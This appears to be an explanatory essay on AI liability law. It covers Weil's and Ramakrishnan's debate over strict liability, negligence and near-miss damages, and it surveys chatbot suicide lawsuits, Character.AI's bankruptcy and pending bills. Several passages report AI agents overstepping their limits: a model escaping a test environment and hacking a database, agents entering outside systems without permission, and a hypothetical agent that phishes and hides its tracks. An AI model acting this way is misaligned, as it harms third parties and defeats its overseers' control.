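Part of the argument is that liability can deprive strangers of benefits. Suppose a developer must pay whenever somebody uses its chatbot's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm. The developer will make the chatbot refuse too often, and people with innocent questions will go without answers. Weil would address such lost benefits through subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that even a large general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse that particular question. Only a subsidy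 for giving useful answers in specified circumstances would help, and no legislature is likely to write one. This reply is strong for everyday chatbots but weaker against a rule confined to catastrophic risk, although Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could clearly define which capabilities are dangerous.

Victims who sue for negligence have to prove what the company did wrong, which can be hard. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide.

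Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence works better when a company could not pay for the harm, and gives an example in a footnote. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a system that, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which have the following expected costs under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
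|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Both cost columns add the price of the regime to an expected loss, which is the risk multiplied by the $5 billion the developer owns or, for society, by $200 billion. The basic regime is the cheapest option for the developer, including compared with doing nothing, which would cost it $100 million. The comprehensive regime is cheapest for society.

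Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million in total with it, compared with an expected $60 million with the basic regime. The developer would therefore upgrade, and society's expected cost would fall by nearly half.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too. On these numbers the incentive is not large enough. Even if courts always found a developer with the basic regime negligent, it would expect to lose only $60 million, so it would choose the basic regime rather than pay $200 million to avoid that loss. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. Negligence therefore does modestly better than strict liability, under which the threshold is $37.5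 billion.

### Reasons not to look, and reasons to gamble

Ramakrishnan's more serious complaints apply to all tort liability. One is that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their own products. A safety test may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury, or that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A company can also cite its tests as proof that it was careful, but it may reasonably prefer not to have unfavorable results on file.

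Strict liability would make what a company knew less important, but it would make evidence about what caused the injury more damaging. A developer might have to choose between offering a model through its own servers, which can record use, and publishing the *weights*, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. If a criminal attacks a hospital with a downloaded copy, the hospital will find it much harder to prove which model was involved. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer a reason to publish, which is the riskier choice. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury might find it careless to publish.

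Makers of drugs and cars face similar temptations, but regulators can order them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse in AI because there is little comparable regulation and society depends on developers to discover the risks. Weil's argument relies on developers' superior knowledge, but although they may know more than regulators, liability can give them a reason to avoid learning more.

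The other complaint is that a company facing ruin has little to lose from a risky bet, a problem economists call *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to lose a $20 billion lawsuit in two years. It could rush out a new system with a one-in-ten chance of earning $30 billion and some chance of causing another disaster. The company survives if the system earns the money, and otherwise the owners lose only what they were about to lose anyway.

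### How near-miss damages fare

Weil designed near-miss damages to deal with insolvency, and in Ramakrishnan's example they can work. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a small accident that exposes the danger, whichever regime the developer chooses. The court charges the developer for the expected harm from the catastrophe, divided by 10% because a near miss happens only that often. The award would be $20 billion under the basic regime, of which the developer could pay only $5 billion, and $2 billion under the comprehensive one. Adding the expected payments to the costs in the table gives the developer an expected cost of about $560 million under the basic regime and $405 million under the comprehensive one. The developer now chooses the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, even though it could not pay the larger award in full.

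The result depends on how often near misses give warning. If the chance of a near miss is 5%, the developer's expected cost is about $310 million under the basic regime and still $405 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer goes back to choosing the basic regime.

Near-miss damages also make concealment more tempting. The award rises in proportion to the risk of catastrophe the jury accepts, and the best evidence of that risk is likely to be in the developer's own files. In the example, if the jury reads a memo and accepts a risk of 1% instead of 0.1%, the award rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. Few ordinary safety tests could cost a company so much. Weil's scheme partly guards against this by having the jury ask what a reasonable developer would have known, so ignorance is not a complete excuse. But a plaintiff would still have to show what the missing tests would have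 found. The developer would also have good reason to settle quickly and privately with anyone hurt in a near miss.

Near-miss awards also increase the temptation to gamble, because they are most likely to bankrupt a developer whose system has just proved dangerous. Weil expects the developer to withdraw such a system after the first failure. A solvent company probably would, but one that owes $20 billion and has $5 billion in assets might keep it running.

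### Whether negligence can reach the decision to build

In July 2026 Weil restated the case for strict liability in a manuscript called *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil again argues that courts applying negligence law do not consider whether the defendant should have carried on the activity in the first place, so a victim loses the case whenever the harm comes from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent.

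Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a system despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. Courts have taken a similar view in other fields. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts let drivers take a longer route for the scenery because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, but society has not given developers a similar licence to release dangerous AI. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Trying that defence might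 expose a developer to punitive damages.

This seems right about a system that is plainly too dangerous to release. Weil's argument is stronger where the risk is tiny and the possible harm enormous. To find a developer careless for accepting a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a jury would have to weigh that chance against all the good the system might do. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this sort because they doubt their competence or prefer to leave the policy to legislators. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether the developer was careless.

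Weil also worries that few victims could prove causation in a system as opaque as AI. A victim who shows that a developer skimped on testing must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless, as they did for patients who could not prove that they would have heeded a missing warning.

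In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would have legislators and judges apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on how AI is used and the type of harm.

### Why Ramakrishnan turned to advance rules

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in a Wall Street Journal article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, that detailed regulation might be premature because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan writes that people still understand AI safety poorly, but that these capabilities are now emerging. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

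The change is partly about timing, but the argument about concealment would be a reason for advance rules even if the capabilities had developed more slowly. The 2024 paper that Ramakrishnan co-wrote with van der Merwe and Anderljung had already leaned towards regulation if it came to a choice. Ramakrishnan now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check the work before anyone gets hurt.

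Legislatures could also fix liability law. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a company injures someone and fails to discover or disclose it. Directors and officers would be personally liable if a catastrophe followed and the company had hired no independent investigators. Personal liability would reach people who still have a lot to lose when the company has nothing left. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes could fully offset the perverse incentives.

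### Harms beyond any firm's means

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making developers' liability for catastrophes limited, strict and exclusive, and requiring them to insure it. The limit would give insurers a definite sum to cover. Strict liability would give insurers more reason to hire engineers to prevent accidents than lawyers to dispute fault. Exclusive liability would let victims sue only the developer and not, for example, the company that rented it computers, so an insurer would know whom to inspect. But the limit would recreate the judgment-proof problem for any harm above it, which is why Weil rejected the cap in the Price-Anderson Act.

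The government could act as insurer of last resort and cover losses above the limit. Congress did something similar for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion and many stopped offering cover. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for AI similar to Price-Anderson. A cheap backstop would compensate victims and keep the market open, but it would not make developers more careful. The risk-based fee that Trout prefers to near-miss damages could make them more careful, even about a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. But the government would need the same uncertain estimate of risk to set the fee that a jury would need to set near-miss damages.

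Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should have to cover the excess, as insurers in American states do when one of them fails. Friedman's preferred safeguard against moral hazard is that the rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own funds.

With that safeguard, the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would still stand to lose $5 billion under the scheme, so any improvement has to come from its rivals. Suppose there are nine of them, each with $5 billion to lose. Together they expect to pay $450 million if the developer uses the basic regime and $45 million if it uses the comprehensive one. The upgrade would save them $405 million and cost the developer $145 million, so they could pay for it and still come out ahead. Friedman expects them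 to negotiate safety agreements of this general kind, and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about whether these are legal.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to measure, but Weil's objection to taxing systems by size applies to them too. The rivals would have to judge for themselves which companies are careful, and to do that they would need to see each other's safety work.

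## Courts, the White House and Congress turn to liability, 2025 to December 2026

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These lawsuits test only part of the case for liability, because the victims were the developers' own users. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that liability matters most for harm to people who don't use the product, since users who dislike a dangerous product can at least switch to a competitor. Lawsuits can make developers careful about either group's safety only if courts allow the claims to proceed.

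### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that its chatbots, which play fictional characters, had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

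UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue, including a product liability claim. Her order treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. Conway said only that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the defendants could have raised the point again later.

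American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia could not recover damages from its publisher. The distinction between ideas and products is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, because the chatbot's words are both the alleged defect and the alleged speech.

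Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide what caused Setzer's death, and no jury did either. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

The law firm Anderson Kill grouped Garcia's case with *Peralta v. Character Technologies*, in Colorado, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California, as tests of whether a chatbot is a product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model he used, to beat a Google launch by a day, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week.

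If the Raines can prove that, they will have evidence of the kind of carelessness that negligence law is meant to deter. They would still have to show that longer testing would have prevented Adam's death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 reply, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

As of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in the chatbot litigation (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025). Seven suits filed in California in 2025 blame OpenAI for users' suicides, according to slides from George Mason University (2026).

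### What the suits revealed and changed

Supporters of liability hope that discovery will expose dangerous practices, but there is little sign so far that it has done so in these two cases. The Raines found the most striking evidence, the conversations themselves, on their son's phone. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 that OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o into a week. Garcia settled before a trial could make the defendants' internal documents public.

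Both developers changed their products. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI added protections for teenagers after the first suits. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. Character.AI's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before. But the lawsuits had prompted much of the news coverage and probably some of the regulators' interest.

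### What a bankrupt developer leaves for claimants

Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and the buyer will receive users' data, except data belonging to people under 18.

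An American bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against the company, and claimants are paid from its remaining assets in a set order. Lenders with a claim on specific property usually come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some debts that the law gives priority. People with injury claims generally share the rest with other ordinary creditors. If lenders and lawyers took $12 million of the $32 million, and ordinary claims came to $200 million, an injured family would collect ten cents on the dollar. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the business free of most of the seller's debts, so a product can stay on the market while the claims over it go unpaid.

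Claimants may recover more if the company had liability insurance or if they can sue somebody richer. Conway had allowed Garcia to pursue Google partly as the supplier of a component. This resembles one of Shavell's remedies for insolvency, which is to extend liability to a solvent party with some control over the risk.

In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only its assets. Character.AI's sale price, about 3% of its old valuation, suggests that a firm's assets can shrink a great deal before a judgment arrives. Developers can therefore become judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would have left victims money that other creditors generally could not reach.

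### California chooses disclosure

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have given developers of the most expensive AI models a statutory duty to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and similarly severe harms. If a violation led to harm, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

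SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

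SB 53 could help people who sue over an accident, though it does not itself make anyone pay for one. A published framework lets a jury compare a company's conduct with its promises. The reporting duty makes it illegal to conceal a serious incident, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's complaint that liability rewards concealment. But a $1 million penalty would do little to encourage honesty if an honest report could help a plaintiff win $1 billion.

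### Frazier and Weil on state liability rules

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a moratorium. According to Weil, Frazier feared that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers most. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law while norms about AI were still forming, and doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply it consistently.

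Weil replied that tort law varies less between states than regulation does, because the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. He added that strict liability avoids a patchwork entirely, because it prescribes no procedures and gives developers the same incentive in every state to make their systems safe enough to justify the damages they may have to pay.

Weil is right that a developer would not need 50 versions of its model to satisfy 50 strict liability laws, but he overstates how uniform those laws would be. States can disagree about which harms count, who must pay and whether to cap damages, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would have to add up its potential liability across all of them. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules. He objects to the moratorium because it would remove state rules without replacing them.

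Weil also argued that liability is well suited to a subject on which experts disagree, because nobody has to settle the size of a risk before someone is hurt. This is a good argument for ordinary compensation, where a court can measure the victim's loss from the injury itself. It does not work for near-miss damages, because a jury would have to estimate the risk that the experts dispute. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

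### When an agent breaks the law by itself

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside organisations' computer systems without permission, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. These incidents exposed a gap in the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. The developer may not have intended a break-in, and nobody can sue the agent itself. Weil, now at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

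Weil had already helped to design a bill to close this gap, Rhode Island's SB 358. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under existing law, Weil argues, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one they can prove. Under SB 358, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay.

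Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. The bill would let a court presume that the AI had the mental state the court would infer from similar conduct by a human, though the developer could rebut the presumption. The bill's approach is narrower than treating AI development as abnormally dangerous, because victims could recover only if the AI behaved in a way that would be wrongful for a person.

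The gap is probably smaller than Weil's warning implies. Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing tort law can handle many AI cases by asking whether the developer behaved reasonably or the product's design was defective, and neither question depends on a machine's state of mind. A hacked company could argue, for example, that the developer failed to isolate its test environment. But negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which may be most of the harm from a hack.

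### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has favoured liability too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. On October 9 the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify any consequences for failing to do so.

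Bessent and Sacks want to rely on existing liability law, which is much less than Weil has asked for, since he wants legislatures to change it. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer must be. The user's instructions also shape what an agent does, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it was unsettled whether users share responsibility.

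According to The Fulcrum, a 2026 framework for federal policy would narrow liability further. Developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability rules. Victims could still sue developers over an agent that acted on its own, but not over cases such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a weapon.

By December the administration was no longer relying on lawsuits alone. Its task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

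### The proposals in Congress

The first federal proposals mostly adapted ordinary products liability to AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could bring cases. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would create similar claims and override state AI regulation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

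Later federal proposals focus on harm to third parties. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would combine liability with rules that apply before harm occurs.

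The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act.

| Proposal | Who could bring a case | Standard of fault | Harm covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs | For developers, failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Hacking by AI agents | Introduced in the Senate |
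| CLAIM Act | Injured third parties | Strict liability | Harm caused by developers' AI agents | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Injured third parties; the government, for civil penalties | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Harm to third parties | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm; a state attorney general | Strict liability | Catastrophes above a set size | Model bill |

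The Hawley-Murphy bill is closest to a negligence standard, so a developer whose limits were reasonable could avoid paying. Stanciuc reports that Trahan's draft would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act also sounds strict because it covers unintended actions. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. This follows Shavell's advice to use liability and regulation together, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

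None of the federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would set a floor and let states adopt stronger protections.

Weil's most distinctive idea has made little progress. The ARCH Act contains neither near-miss damages nor a duty to insure, and press accounts of the Hawley-Murphy bill, the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act don't mention them.

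### A model bill that starts at 100 deaths

The ARCH Act adopts the part of Weil's proposal that treats frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Institute's summary of the bill, calls such proof an impossible burden when the evidence is in a few companies' laboratories. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

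But the ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes, in which an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill would not cover Weil's clinical-trial example, in which 100 participants fall ill and suffer $10 million of harm, though they could still sue under other laws, which the bill preserves. Unlike near-miss damages, the bill covers only the harms most likely to exceed what a developer can pay.

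According to the ARCH Act's findings, these harms can be too large for a victim or a business customer to insure against, yet the bill does not require developers to carry insurance. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer chose the cheapest safety regime under strict liability alone. The bill would not change that result unless other developers had contributed to the model. Victims could then collect the full amount from any of them, so more money would be available for compensation.

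The bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over 12 months, so separate incidents can also meet the threshold together. If courts found that a company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the company might be strictly liable for all of them. With 99 deaths, the families would have to rely on existing law, as Garcia and the Raines did.

The ARCH Act better addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability encourages developers to publish their models' weights. A developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derivative within five years. It could not avoid liability by arguing that somebody else was running the model, though victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm.

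### The European Union

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026.
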